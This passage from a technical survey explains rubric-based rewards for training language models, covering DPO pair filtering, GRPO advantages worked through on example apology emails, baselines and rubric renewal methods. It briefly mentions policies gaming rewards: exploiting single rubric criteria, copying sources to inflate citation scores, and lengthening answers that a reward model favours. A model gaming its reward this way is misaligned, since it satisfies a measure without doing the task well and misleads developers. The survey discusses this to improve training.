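*DCRM* (2025) proposes a broader measure that divides the reward gap by how much the two answers differ in wording and in probability under the reference. A high value means that a large difference in quality comes with few other differences. *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* (2026) instead checks whether a particular criterion explains the preference. One judge scores both answers on the criterion, and another scores their general quality without seeing it. The resulting gaps, $\Delta_A$ and $\Delta_B$, must both be positive, and the pair stays only if

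$$\frac{\Delta_A}{\max(\Delta_A, \Delta_B) + \varepsilon} \ge 0.6$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose one email beats another by 0.4 on not blaming the courier but by 0.8 on general quality. The ratio is about 0.5, so the pair goes, because most of its difference lies elsewhere.

Training itself can reveal suspicious pairs. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) measures how far the policy agrees with each label:

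$$m = \tanh\!\Big(\tfrac{\beta}{2}\,\big[h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)\big]\Big)$$

This is 0 for every pair at the start and moves towards 1 as the policy learns to favour the chosen answer. A value near −1 means the policy has learned from the other pairs to strongly favour the rejected answer. The label may be wrong, or the pair may contain a rare requirement that the policy hasn't learned yet. Deleting all such pairs would remove some of the most useful ones, so a developer should read a sample first.

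## Using rubric scores in GRPO, and choosing a baseline

GRPO trains on every email in the group, including the middle drafts that a best-and-worst DPO pair leaves out. However, it requires running the judge throughout training, and small errors in the judge's scores can have large effects.

### One training step

Each step of training goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of prompts, each with a rubric stored before training began.
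2. Sample a group of answers to each prompt from the current policy.
3. Have the judge score every answer with the stored rubric for its prompt.
4. Subtract the baseline from each score, and usually divide by the group's standard deviation, to get the advantages.
5. Update the policy, and start the next step with the new version.

In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) ran this loop on questions drawn from scientific and technical documents. Each step used 64 prompts with 32 answers each, so the judge scored 2,048 answers per update, and judging took most of the running time. They wrote the rubrics once with a 120-billion-parameter model but used a 20-billion-parameter model as the judge, because it had to run at every step. If the program couldn't parse the judge's output, the answer got zero. This avoids giving undeserved credit, but a formatting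 error in the judge's output can give a good answer a strongly negative advantage.

Their judge scores all the criteria in one call. Fu and colleagues make a separate call for each criterion, as does *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*. For eight emails and four criteria, that means 32 calls instead of eight. The calls can run in parallel, so they mostly add computation rather than waiting time.

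The judge must score all the answers in a group with the same rubric, because otherwise the advantages would partly reflect which rubric was easier. If the judge scored the courier draft with a rubric that left out the criterion about blame, the draft would meet every criterion, score 1.00, and tie with the clean draft.

A developer can still change the rubric between groups. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly removes some criteria during training to make it harder for the policy to exploit any single one, but it removes the same criteria for every answer in a group. The remaining criteria then have the same total weight for each answer, so that total cancels when GRPO standardises the scores.

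### The four emails as a GRPO group

With weights of 1.0, 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3, the four drafts have a mean score of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.161.

| Draft | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.000 | +0.250 | +1.56 |
| Courier | 0.767 | +0.017 | +0.10 |
| Long | 0.667 | −0.083 | −0.52 |
| Cold | 0.567 | −0.183 | −1.14 |

The update makes the clean draft much more likely and the cold draft much less likely.

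The slight push towards the courier draft may not last. If the policy improves until a typical group has three clean drafts and one courier draft, the mean is 0.942 and the courier draft's advantage is −1.73, although its score hasn't changed. The group mean rises as the policy improves, so an answer that had a positive advantage early in training can have a negative one later.

Because of this dependence on the group, one wrong verdict changes every advantage. *SetGRPO* (2026), which traces how grading errors reach the update, points out that the answers share a centre and a scale, so each answer's coefficient depends on the whole group's rewards. Suppose the judge overlooks the discount in the clean draft and scores that draft 0.667. The clean draft's advantage falls from +1.56 to 0, and the courier draft's rises from +0.10 to +1.41. The policy would then learn mainly to blame the courier,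 even though the judge assessed the courier draft correctly.

### When the scores barely differ

Dividing by the standard deviation exaggerates small differences when all the answers are about equally good. Scores of 0.76, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.74 have a standard deviation of only 0.007, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The best and worst emails are 2.83 apart in advantage, slightly more than the 2.70 between the clean and cold drafts, although their scores differ by less than a twentieth as much.

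In a group like this, the ranking may be mostly noise. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) separates the gap that GRPO uses into the true gap and the judge's error:

$$\hat{r}_i - \mathrm{mean}(\hat{r}) = \big(r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)\big) + \big(\xi_i - \mathrm{mean}(\xi)\big)$$

Here $\hat{r}_i$ is the observed score, $r_i$ the score that a perfectly consistent judge would give, and $\xi_i$ the error. Suppose the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05, as in the earlier DPO example. An email whose true score is 0.01 above the average of its group of four would then get a negative advantage 41% of the time. The clean draft, which is 0.25 above average, would almost never get one.

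Having several criteria helps somewhat. Bhattarai and colleagues show that if errors on different criteria are independent and have the same variance, the weighted score has that variance divided by an effective number of criteria:

$$M_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_k w_k\big)^2}{\sum_k w_k^2}$$

For the email rubric, this is about 3.5, close to the 4 that equal weights would give. But a judge that is lenient about one criterion is often lenient about the others too, and these shared errors don't average out.

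The problem is worse for fractional scores than for pass/fail rewards. With eight answers marked 0 or 1, the standard deviation is between 0.33 and 0.5 unless all eight agree, so dividing by it changes little. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) trained recommendation models on a fractional reward, the share of people who had named an item. If one answer matched an item that one person in 40 had named, and the rest matched nothing, that answer got the same advantage as if all 40 had named the item. One run collapsed after about 850 steps. Another run, which also controlled answer length, was stable, and the paper treats the amplification as a worst case rather than the usual result.

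### Leaving out the division

The most direct remedy is to subtract the group's mean without dividing by its standard deviation. The near-tied emails would then get +0.01, 0, 0 and −0.01, while the clean draft would keep its +0.25. The judge's errors remain, but GRPO no longer magnifies them in groups with nearly tied scores, where they matter most.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed this change, along with dropping the division by answer length, and called the result Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"). In its tests on mathematics, Dr. GRPO stopped answers from growing excessively long and made wrong answers much shorter. Because Dr. GRPO removed both divisions, those tests don't isolate the effect of the standard deviation.

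*AlphaBet* (2026) isolates the effect of the division by training a model to forecast events with and without it, under two different scoring rules. With the division, the model's probabilities became too extreme. Removing it made them significantly better and did not significantly change how often the model's top choice was right. This result is relevant to rubrics because the size of a rubric reward also carries information.

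Other results are less encouraging. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a one-billion-parameter model solved 52.6% of school mathematics problems with standard GRPO, and 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs without either division. These gains are about as large as the difference between two runs of the same method. In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, dividing by each group's standard deviation helped a two-billion-parameter model.

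Without the division by the standard deviation, the scale of the rewards also matters. A rubric with a total weight of 10 would change the policy more than one with a total of 3, unless the developer divides each score by its rubric's total weight. The developer can also make harder prompts count for more by scaling up the rewards for those prompts, which standard GRPO would cancel out.

For rubric scores from a noisy judge, not dividing by the standard deviation seems the better default, though this is based more on arithmetic than on experiments with rubrics. A milder option is to add a constant to it before dividing. Bhattarai and colleagues add $10^{-8}$, which only prevents division by zero. Adding 0.05 would reduce the top advantage in the near-tied group from 1.41 to about 0.18, while the clean draft would still get an advantage of about 1.19.

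### Groups with no signal

Leaving out the division doesn't help when all four emails get the same score, because every advantage is still zero. For a pass/fail reward, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, give the probability of this as

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

where $p$ is the chance that one answer passes and $G$ is the number of answers. With eight answers and a pass rate of 10%, 43% of groups give no signal. Sampling 16 answers would lower that to 19%, at twice the cost. The prompts that the policy most needs to learn from are therefore among those most likely to contribute nothing.

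Partial credit from a rubric reduces the number of groups that give no training signal. *ARBOR* (2026), which trains models to search for information, added rubric scores to a reward based on the final answer. This gave a signal to 32–42% of the groups that previously had none. The rubric scores helped most in groups where every attempt had failed and least where every attempt had succeeded.

Bansal and colleagues found that having a signal isn't enough. They trained a small Qwen3 model to rewrite search queries and measured how often a passage with the answer appeared in the top three results. One reward was pass/fail, another graded the search results automatically, and a third combined that grade with a rubric score.

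| Reward | Groups with a signal | Answer in top three |
|---|---|---|
| None (original question) | – | 71.9% |
| Pass/fail | 6.5% | 68.0% |
| Automatic grade | 41.4% | 71.9% |
| Automatic grade and rubric | 44.6% | 74.0% |

The automatic grade gave a signal to far more groups, but the model trained on it did no better than searching with the original question. Adding the rubric gave a signal to only a few more groups but produced all of the improvement, so what the rubric measured mattered more than the number of groups with a signal. The researchers used one fixed rubric, based on experts' grades for about 100 rewrites, so the result is evidence that a rubric's content matters, but it doesn't show whether writing a new rubric for each prompt helps.

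Even when scores vary, much of the variation may be useless to GRPO. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) found that only 9–20% of the variance in rubric scores on medical and science prompts was between answers to the same prompt. The rest came from differences between prompts, which disappear when GRPO subtracts the group mean. The paper's own reward, based on a statistical theory of test scoring, raised the within-prompt share by a factor of 1.2 to 2.2.

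Another way to get more signal from each group is to standardise the scores for each criterion separately before combining them. *V-Rubrics* (2026) does this for models that describe and reason about images. This keeps a criterion that only some answers meet from being outweighed by the others. When it can, the judge also identifies the sentence that led to its verdict, and the criterion's advantage applies only to the answer up to that point. In the email example, the words after the discount would no longer get credit for it.

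Rescaling can exaggerate small differences. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) rescales criterion scores within the group but doesn't let rescaling move a whole group across the threshold for an acceptable answer. Without that limit, the least bad of several answers that all fail an essential criterion could get full credit.

Developers can also discard tied groups and sample new ones, a method called DAPO. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, observe that GRPO divides by the standard deviation of a group's rewards, Dr. GRPO doesn't, and DAPO drops groups where it is zero. *RISED* (2026) tests a stronger form of selection, which samples groups for 128 prompts and trains on the 64 with the most varied rewards, so half of the sampling and judging goes unused. If the judge scores inconsistently, this kind of selection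 would also favour groups whose scores vary for that reason.

The remedy depends on why the scores are equal. If every email fails, partial credit or a better example can help. If every email meets every criterion, the model can't learn anything more from that group under that rubric. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) attributes the tied groups in its own training to this kind of saturation.

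### What each answer has to beat

The usual baseline is the group mean, which needs no extra answers or judge calls. Bhattarai and colleagues leave the answer being assessed out of that mean. For the clean draft, the mean of the other three is 0.667, so the difference is 0.333 instead of 0.25. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, shows that leaving the answer out only multiplies every difference by $G/(G-1)$, here 4/3. The choice between the two versions therefore matters very little.

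Rubric-ARM's judge compares pairs of answers, so Xu and colleagues compare each rollout with the policy's greedy answer in both orders and give it a reward of 1, 0.5 or 0 based on the results. GRPO then subtracts the group mean from these rewards as usual.

Suppose the greedy email is about as good as the courier draft. The clean draft wins both times and gets 1, the courier draft wins once and gets 0.5, and the other two drafts get 0. The mean is 0.375, and the advantages are about +1.51, +0.30, −0.90 and −0.90. The long and cold drafts now tie because the comparison records only that each lost.

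The reward compares each draft with the greedy answer, but GRPO still uses the group mean as the baseline. When all four drafts beat the greedy answer, they get the same reward, so subtracting the mean leaves no signal. If the greedy answer were the only baseline, GRPO would reinforce all four.

The policy's greedy answer becomes harder to beat as the policy improves. If each rollout eventually has only a 10% chance of winning and otherwise loses in both orders, 43% of groups of eight will contain no winner and give no signal. In the other groups, a rare winner will get a large advantage. The same email can also earn 1 early in training and 0 later, so the average reward can stay flat while the policy improves. The average pointwise score shows progress more directly because the standard for each score stays the same.

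*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) uses a simpler comparison to train image generators. The policy makes two images for a prompt, and the judge picks the better one in a single call. The winner's advantage is a fixed positive number $\lambda$, and the loser's is a fixed negative number $-\gamma$, with no group mean. This is very close to GRPO with two answers, where the formula always gives +1 and −1, however large or small the gap between the two scores.

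Every comparison therefore produces a signal, even if both images are excellent or both are terrible, but a near-tie counts as much as a clear win. A single call also can't show whether the verdict depends on the order of the images. Without rubrics, the paper's judges showed a gap of 30–35 points between the two orders. Rubrics made with human guidance reduced the gap to 9–10 points, which is still enough to produce some wrong rewards.

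The table compares the cost of judging for one prompt.

| Method | Answers | Judge calls | With 8 rollouts and 4 criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group mean, whole rubric in one call | $G$ | $G$ | 8 |
| Group mean, one call per criterion | $G$ | $G \times K$ | 32 |
| Greedy answer, both orders | $G+1$ | $2G$ | 16 |
| Two-sample comparison | 2 | 1 | not applicable |

The two-sample method takes little compute, but the model learns from only two answers at a time. Comparison calls are also longer, because the judge has to read both answers.

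With Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge, *Auto-Rubric as Reward* raised the image generator FLUX.1-dev from 0.66 to 0.80 on GenEval, a test of whether images contain what the prompt describes. With a much smaller judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, the score rose to 0.74. Gains in image editing were small, for example from 4.35 to 4.43 on one benchmark. These gains are measured against the model before training, so they don't show whether the two-sample comparison works better than a group mean. The method first writes rubrics for individual examples, then merges them into one rubric per task for training.

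The group mean with pointwise scores is the natural baseline to try first with a rubric. It uses the partial credit the judge has already assigned, and needs one judge call per answer if the judge can score the whole rubric at once. The greedy comparison makes more sense when a judge is good at choosing between answers but poor at scoring them.

### The main experiment in *Rubrics as Rewards*

Gunjal and colleagues used the group mean and pointwise scores. They trained Qwen2.5-7B for 300 steps, with separate policies for medical and science prompts. The policy wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini scored them. The researchers compared five sources of reward:

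- *Direct scoring:* the judge rates each answer from 1 to 10, seeing only the prompt and the answer.
- *Reference scoring:* the judge gives the same kind of rating after comparing the answer with a reference answer.
- *Generic rubric:* the judge checks the same four criteria for every prompt, covering correctness, completeness, concision and usefulness, all with equal weight.
- *Per-prompt rubric with a weighted sum:* the explicit aggregation described earlier.
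- *Per-prompt rubric with an overall score:* the implicit aggregation described earlier.

They tested the medical policies on HealthBench and the science policies on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The overall score with a per-prompt rubric did best, beating direct scoring by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond. These are relative gains, so a 31% gain would raise a score of 20% to about 26%. Both per-prompt methods also beat the original model and Qwen's own instruction-tuned version.

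The generic rubric did worse than the per-prompt rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues explain that fixed criteria miss what a particular prompt requires and the common mistakes in answers to it. This result is some of the most direct evidence for writing a rubric per prompt. The fair comparison is with per-prompt rubrics scored by a weighted sum, since the generic rubric used a sum too. But the generic rubric had only about half as many criteria as the others, which could explain part of the difference.

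The 31% figure probably overstates what the rubrics contributed, because a model wrote them from reference answers that the direct scorer was not given. The rubrics' lead over reference scoring was small. In the separate experiment on HealthBench prompts described earlier, the reference answer alone accounted for about two thirds of the gain over direct scoring.

Reference answers seem to be more useful for grading than for imitation. In the same experiment, the model fine-tuned directly on expert answers scored 20.4%, lower than any GRPO run.

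The gain also varied a lot with the training data. Rubrics beat direct scoring by about 50% in the experiment on HealthBench prompts, but by only about 10% in the earlier comparison of judges, when GPT-4o-mini did the scoring. GPT-4o-mini also graded the final HealthBench answers, so some of the improvement may reflect that judge's biases. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is smaller but less open to this problem, because those questions have known answers.

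Bhattarai and colleagues found similar evidence on science questions. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with rubrics based on passages shown to the judge but not to the policy. On new questions of the same kind, the average rubric score rose from 26.1% to 71.7%, while ordinary fine-tuning reached 41.8%. Accuracy rose from 24.2% to 32.3% on GPQA-Diamond and from 50.1% to 52.9% on MATH, a set of competition problems.

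The rise to 71.7% is large, but the same model judged both the training and test answers. Gains on outside benchmarks were more modest and came from a single training run. On GPQA-Diamond, which offers four choices per question, the original model did no better than guessing. The researchers also didn't train a policy on scores without a rubric, so their results show that the whole method can work but don't show how much the rubric added.

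### Using failed criteria to write a better answer

GRPO can only reinforce answers that the policy writes. If every email blames the courier, the least bad one still gets a positive advantage. *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (Bi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with RGR-GRPO, which uses the rubric to improve an answer as well as to score it.

For each prompt, the method works as follows:

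1. The policy writes seven answers, and the judge checks each one against the rubric.
2. If the best answer meets every criterion, the policy writes an eighth in the normal way.
3. Otherwise, the policy receives the prompt, its best answer and the criteria which that answer failed, and writes an improved version.
4. The judge scores the eighth answer, and GRPO computes advantages for the whole group.

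Suppose the policy writes only the courier, long and cold drafts. The courier draft is the best of the three, and its advantage under the standard formula would be +1.22. RGR-GRPO shows the policy this draft and the criterion about blame, and the policy rewrites it as the clean draft. The group is now the one in the worked example, and the courier draft's advantage drops to +0.10. A good answer gives the policy something better to learn from and raises the average that the other answers are compared with.

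The rewritten answer came from a prompt with extra help, so the policy might hardly ever write it unaided. Bi and colleagues therefore replace the usual probability ratio for this answer with

$$f = \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_\theta + 0.1}$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the policy gives each token without the help. The push on a token is strongest when this probability is about 0.1, and only about a third as strong when it is 0.9. The update therefore concentrates on words that the policy finds unlikely but possible. The researchers also remove clipping and the KL penalty, and leave out the division by the standard deviation.

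They trained on about 10,000 questions with known answers, mostly outside mathematics. OpenAI's o3 wrote a reference solution for each question and then a rubric, with one set of criteria for facts and another for the reasoning process. An answer that meets all the factual criteria gets the full reward even if its reasoning differs from the reference, so other valid methods are not penalized. The table shows average scores on twelve benchmarks.

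| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8 | 44.6 |
| GRPO, right or wrong final answer | 42.9 | 52.3 |
| GRPO, overall score compared with reference | 43.4 | 52.7 |
| GRPO, rubric | 43.6 | 53.7 |
| LUFFY (adds answers from o3) | 41.4 | 50.5 |
| RGR-GRPO | 45.5 | 55.8 |

The rubric reward alone was only slightly better than the other rewards, especially for the smaller model. Adding the rewritten answers made a larger difference, about two points for both models. LUFFY, which mixes answers from o3 into the group, did worse than ordinary GRPO. Bi and colleagues attribute this to instability from training on answers too unlike the policy's own. Rewrites by the policy itself are closer to its usual answers, which may be why they helped.

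Removing the check in step 2 lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's average to 53.8, almost exactly its score with the rubric reward alone. Rewriting an answer when the group already contains a perfect one seems to add unfamiliar text without giving the model much to learn.

These results come from questions with correct answers, and the paper reports each method's best checkpoint, which may inflate all the scores. For open-ended tasks like the email, RGR-GRPO also depends more heavily on the rubric, because the criteria shape what the policy writes as well as how the judge scores it. If a criterion is wrong, RGR-GRPO will prompt the policy to satisfy it and then reward the policy for doing so.

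## How often to renew the answers and the rubrics

Stale answers and a stale rubric can each hold back a training run, and they need different remedies. Answers go stale when the policy no longer writes like the samples it learns from. The policy then needs to generate new ones, because a better rubric can't fix pairs built around mistakes that it no longer makes. A rubric goes stale when every new email meets all its criteria, or when the emails fail in a way that no criterion names, such as promising a refund that the shop never offered. Generating more emails doesn't fix this, so the criteria need to be revised.

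GRPO samples new answers at every step, so stale answers are mainly a problem for DPO. A stale rubric affects both methods.

### How fresh the answers need to be

Lanchantin and colleagues tested the effect of fresher answers by varying the synchronisation interval $s$, the number of updates between refreshes of the model that writes the answers. With $s = 10$, the answers come from a policy at most nine updates old. The researchers call anything between online ($s = 1$) and offline training semi-online.

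They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems and, separately, on 1,000 ordinary requests from WildChat. A program marked the mathematics answers right or wrong, and a reward model called Athene-RM-8B scored the replies to the requests. Neither reward came from a rubric, so the results are evidence about fresh answers in general. Training on the requests ran for 1,500 updates, with 32 updates per pass, so the offline run could go through the same requests about 47 times, always with answers from the starting model.

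| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 100$ | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 10$ | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 5$ | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

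Offline DPO improved scores only about half as much as online DPO on most of these tests. On mathematics, refreshing the answers every 100 updates closed the gap. Lanchantin and colleagues conclude that semi-online and online training perform about equally well, but this is less clear for the ordinary requests, which are closer to the tasks that rubrics are for. On those requests, training with $s = 100$ was too unstable to use, and $s = 10$ scored 7.4 points below online DPO on Arena-Hard.

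A longer interval lets the program generate the answers for all $s$ updates in parallel, and a rubric judge could score them ahead of time in the same way. This reduces waiting, but the judge still has to score as many answers.

A value of $s$ that works well in one experiment may not in another, because $s$ counts updates, and updates differ in how far they move the policy. RLCF's single round of DPO takes about a hundred updates, the same as one interval at $s = 100$, but its batches contain 1,024 pairs, while the batches of WildChat requests contained only about 31 prompts. A more direct method is to measure how likely the current policy is to write the stored answers, and to sample new ones when that probability has fallen a long way.

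Anyone refreshing the answers must also decide whether to refresh the reference policy in the DPO loss. In the mathematics runs, keeping the old reference raised the risk that answers would become very short and performance would drop. On the ordinary requests, answers tended to get longer because the reward model gives longer answers higher scores, so the researchers chose checkpoints using a reward adjusted for length.

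### One round of DPO or several

Rubric studies have mostly tested a coarser kind of renewal, iterative DPO. Xu et al. and Jiang et al. compared it with a single round of DPO, training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on preference pairs chosen by several rubric-based evaluators. In the table, the score before each arrow is from one round and the score after it is from iterative DPO. The middle column averages Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval scores, with and without their adjustments for style and length. WildBench uses difficult requests from real users.

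| Evaluator | IFEval | Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric-ARM | 80.4 → 80.8 | 51.7 → 53.4 | 53.7 → 55.7 |
| Rubric-ARROW | 80.7 → 80.3 | 50.7 → 53.0 | 53.6 → 55.2 |
| Rubric-ARROW before reinforcement learning | 78.0 → 79.4 | 47.4 → 49.4 | 51.8 → 53.2 |
| RIFL, from He and colleagues | 79.4 → 79.7 | 47.5 → 49.7 | 52.6 → 54.0 |
| Rubric-RM | 79.5 → 79.4 | 48.6 → 51.3 | 53.6 → 54.0 |
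| RLCF | 78.6 → 79.5 | 44.1 → 46.0 | 50.5 → 49.7 |

The average score on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval rose by 1.7 to 2.7 points with every evaluator, and the WildBench score rose with five of the six. The score on IFEval, which uses a program to check whether responses follow explicit instructions, barely changed in most cases and fell slightly in two. This may be because the policy learns the hard rules in the first round, so later pairs differ mostly in general quality.

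Some of the apparent gain comes from longer answers. With Rubric-ARROW, the AlpacaEval score rose from 49.1 to 51.4, but the length-adjusted score fell from 45.7 to 45.5. RLCF's average also doesn't show that its two Arena-Hard scores moved in opposite directions. The ordinary score fell from 54.6 to 51.1, while the style-adjusted score rose from 48.4 to 54.6.

In Xu and colleagues' own tests, RLCF's InFoBench score rose slightly, from 81.5 to 81.8. It seems to fall on this benchmark too if the first score is instead the 84.1 reported in the original paper.

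Extra rounds also add training, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of fresh answers. Rubric-ARM's average score rose with each of three iterations, but more updates on more pairs might have raised it even if every answer had come from the starting policy. A fair comparison would train one model on fresh pairs and another on the same number of pairs from the starting policy. Lanchantin and colleagues came close to this by varying freshness within runs of similar length, though without rubrics. Together, these results make it likely that fresh answers help rubric-based DPO, but they don't show by how much.

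### How a rubric stops being useful

A rubric can quickly stop being useful for training. In *DRACO* (2026), which trains agents on long tasks, scores against fixed rubrics reached the mid-90s within about 25 steps and stayed there, so the agents had little to learn from for most of the run.

One saturated criterion does no harm, because it leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged, and keeping it helps keep the model from regressing on that criterion. Saturation becomes a problem when too few of the other criteria still separate good emails from bad ones.

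A gap in the rubric is harder to notice, because the scores can keep rising. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues give the example of a prompt that asks how to test for carbon dioxide, with a rubric that rewards mentioning that limewater turns milky. An answer that mentions this and adds an irrelevant fact about solubility can earn the same full marks as one that adds a useful explanation that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide.

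Rubrics can also be too strict at first. *EvoRubrics* (2026) observes that when the policy is still weak, every answer may score low on a demanding rubric. Criteria that every answer fails may become useful later, so a developer should be slower to delete them than criteria that every answer meets.

### Drawing new criteria from fresh answers

Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, add criteria during GRPO. Their method, OnlineRubrics, starts from a rubric written by people and does the following for each prompt in a training step:

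1. The current policy writes eight answers, and a control policy writes eight more. The control is either the starting policy or the policy from the previous step.
2. A language model compares the answers in eight pairs. It writes weighted criteria for differences that the rubric doesn't cover, and must base each one on something in the answers.
3. The model merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
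4. The judge scores the current policy's answers on the original and new criteria together, and GRPO updates the policy.

If one apology email promises free delivery and the other doesn't, comparing them could produce a criterion against offering more than the 10% discount. The method keeps the human rubric, so the word limit doesn't have to be derived again from comparisons.

Rezaei and colleagues give a mathematical reason for adding criteria. Let $g_U$ be the policy gradient under the true reward and $g_R$ the gradient under the rubric's reward. If the true reward is a weighted sum of yes/no criteria and the rubric has some of them with the right weights, then

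$$\|g_U - g_R\| \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\|^2}\;\;\|w_I\|_1$$

where $\|w_I\|_1$ is the total size of the weights on the missing criteria. Adding a missing criterion lowers this limit on the error. The result doesn't cover mistaken criteria, though, and a language model can easily write those.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,500 general prompts. The rubric scores below come from separate prompts whose human-written rubrics never changed.

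| Criteria used in training | Rubric score | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 55.4 | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
| Human rubric, fixed | 61.0 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
| Plus the same general criteria for every prompt | 59.4 | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 |
| Plus criteria from single answers | 62.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 |
| Plus pairwise criteria, starting policy as control | 62.7 | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 |
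| Plus pairwise criteria, previous policy as control | 63.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

Pairwise criteria gave the best results on the outside benchmarks. The largest gain was 8.6 points on AlpacaEval, or 2.4 points after adjustment for length. In a separate run on expert science and mathematics prompts, accuracy on GPQA-Diamond rose from 36.2% with the fixed human rubric to 38.1%.

The two controls did about equally well, so the comparison doesn't seem to require pairing an old answer with a new one. But the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from renewing the criteria. The single-answer method used only answers from the starting policy, so it lacked both the fresh answers and the comparisons that OnlineRubrics used. Rezaei and colleagues didn't test making the pairwise comparisons just once, before training, which would take less computation.

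*DR Tulu* also writes new criteria at every step, but adds a rule for discarding them. Before training, a program searches the web for each question, and a language model uses the results to write criteria that stay for the whole run. During training, GPT-4.1 reads all the answers to a question and the sources the policy found, then writes criteria that reward useful discoveries or penalise bad habits, such as copying sources word for word to improve citation scores.

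These later criteria go into a buffer of limited size. After scoring a group of answers, the program removes any criterion on which they all got the same score, then keeps those whose scores have the highest standard deviation. This limits the judge's work, but it can discard important criteria. Among eight answers, a yes/no criterion that half of them meet has a standard deviation of 0.5, while one that a single answer fails has 0.33. A rare but serious error could lose its place to an ordinary difference in style. The rule also drops a criterion that every answer fails, even if the policy badly needs to learn it.

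Reinforcement learning with evolving rubrics raised the fine-tuned model's average on four research benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6. This large gain doesn't show that evolving rubrics beat fixed ones, because the comparison has no run with fixed rubrics.

### Replacing only saturated criteria

Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RARE*, ran that comparison on a different task, writing video scripts. Their method changes less of the rubric. It can replace a criterion only when every answer in the group gets full credit on it, and it keeps criteria that every answer fails. A language model looks for differences between the answers that the remaining criteria miss, and writes a replacement worth the same number of points. The judge then scores the same answers on the replacement before the policy update, so no new sampling is needed.

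The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model four times with each method and graded the scripts on twelve fixed measures.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 63.7 |
| Fixed rubric for each prompt | 72.0 |
| Fixed rubric for each type of video | 72.8 |
| DR Tulu's method, adapted to scripts | 70.4 |
| RARE, new criteria reward good qualities | 74.0 |
| RARE, new criteria penalise observed flaws | 75.8 |

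The adapted version of DR Tulu's method did worse than keeping the rubric fixed. Script writing gives the method no search results to use, so we can't judge the original system by this result, but it does show that changing criteria during training can make a policy worse. Fixed per-prompt rubrics also did slightly worse than rubrics shared across a type of video. In this experiment, writing a rubric for each prompt helped only when the researchers kept it up to date.

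In RARE, criteria about flaws worked better than criteria about good qualities. Gunjal and colleagues found that criteria about pitfalls made no difference, but their generator had to predict the policy's mistakes, whereas RARE's generator is shown them before it writes the criteria.

GPT-5.4 both wrote the replacements and graded the final scripts, which may have favoured RARE. Any such bias is unlikely to explain all of the gains, because blind comparisons by people also supported them.

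### When to change the criteria

A developer can also plan the changes in advance. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, write one list of criteria for all prompts and introduce them one at a time. A frozen copy of the starting model compares every pair of answers in a group on each active criterion, and an answer's reward is its weighted win rate. When $k$ criteria are active, the weights are

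$$w_{\text{newest}} = \frac{1}{2}, \qquad w_{\text{older}} = \frac{1}{2(k-1)} \ \text{ each}$$

and a single criterion gets all the weight. With four active criteria, the newest has a weight of 0.5 and the others have about 0.17 each. The older criteria still count, so the policy can't freely abandon what it has learned.

For short stories, the researchers added a criterion every 100 steps. They chose this interval after training models on one criterion each for 200 steps. The models kept improving on their criteria, but the overall quality of their stories peaked at around step 100 and then declined.

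With the full method, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model beat its original version 73.9% of the time on FictionBench, a test of story writing. The win rate was 69.6% with pairwise rewards and a fixed rubric, but only 55.7% with the curriculum and ordinary scores, so most of the gain on stories came from comparing answers. Three random orders of the criteria gave win rates between 73.9% and 81.0%, so a planned order doesn't seem to matter much.

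The curriculum mattered more on HealthBench, where criteria are easier to check. The researchers used 13 general criteria and added one every 50 steps. Scores rose by 14.6% with the full method, 13.4% with the curriculum alone, 13.5% with rubrics specific to each prompt, and 8.3% with a fixed rubric. This challenges the idea that every prompt needs its own rubric, although the researchers built their general criteria from HealthBench's rubrics.

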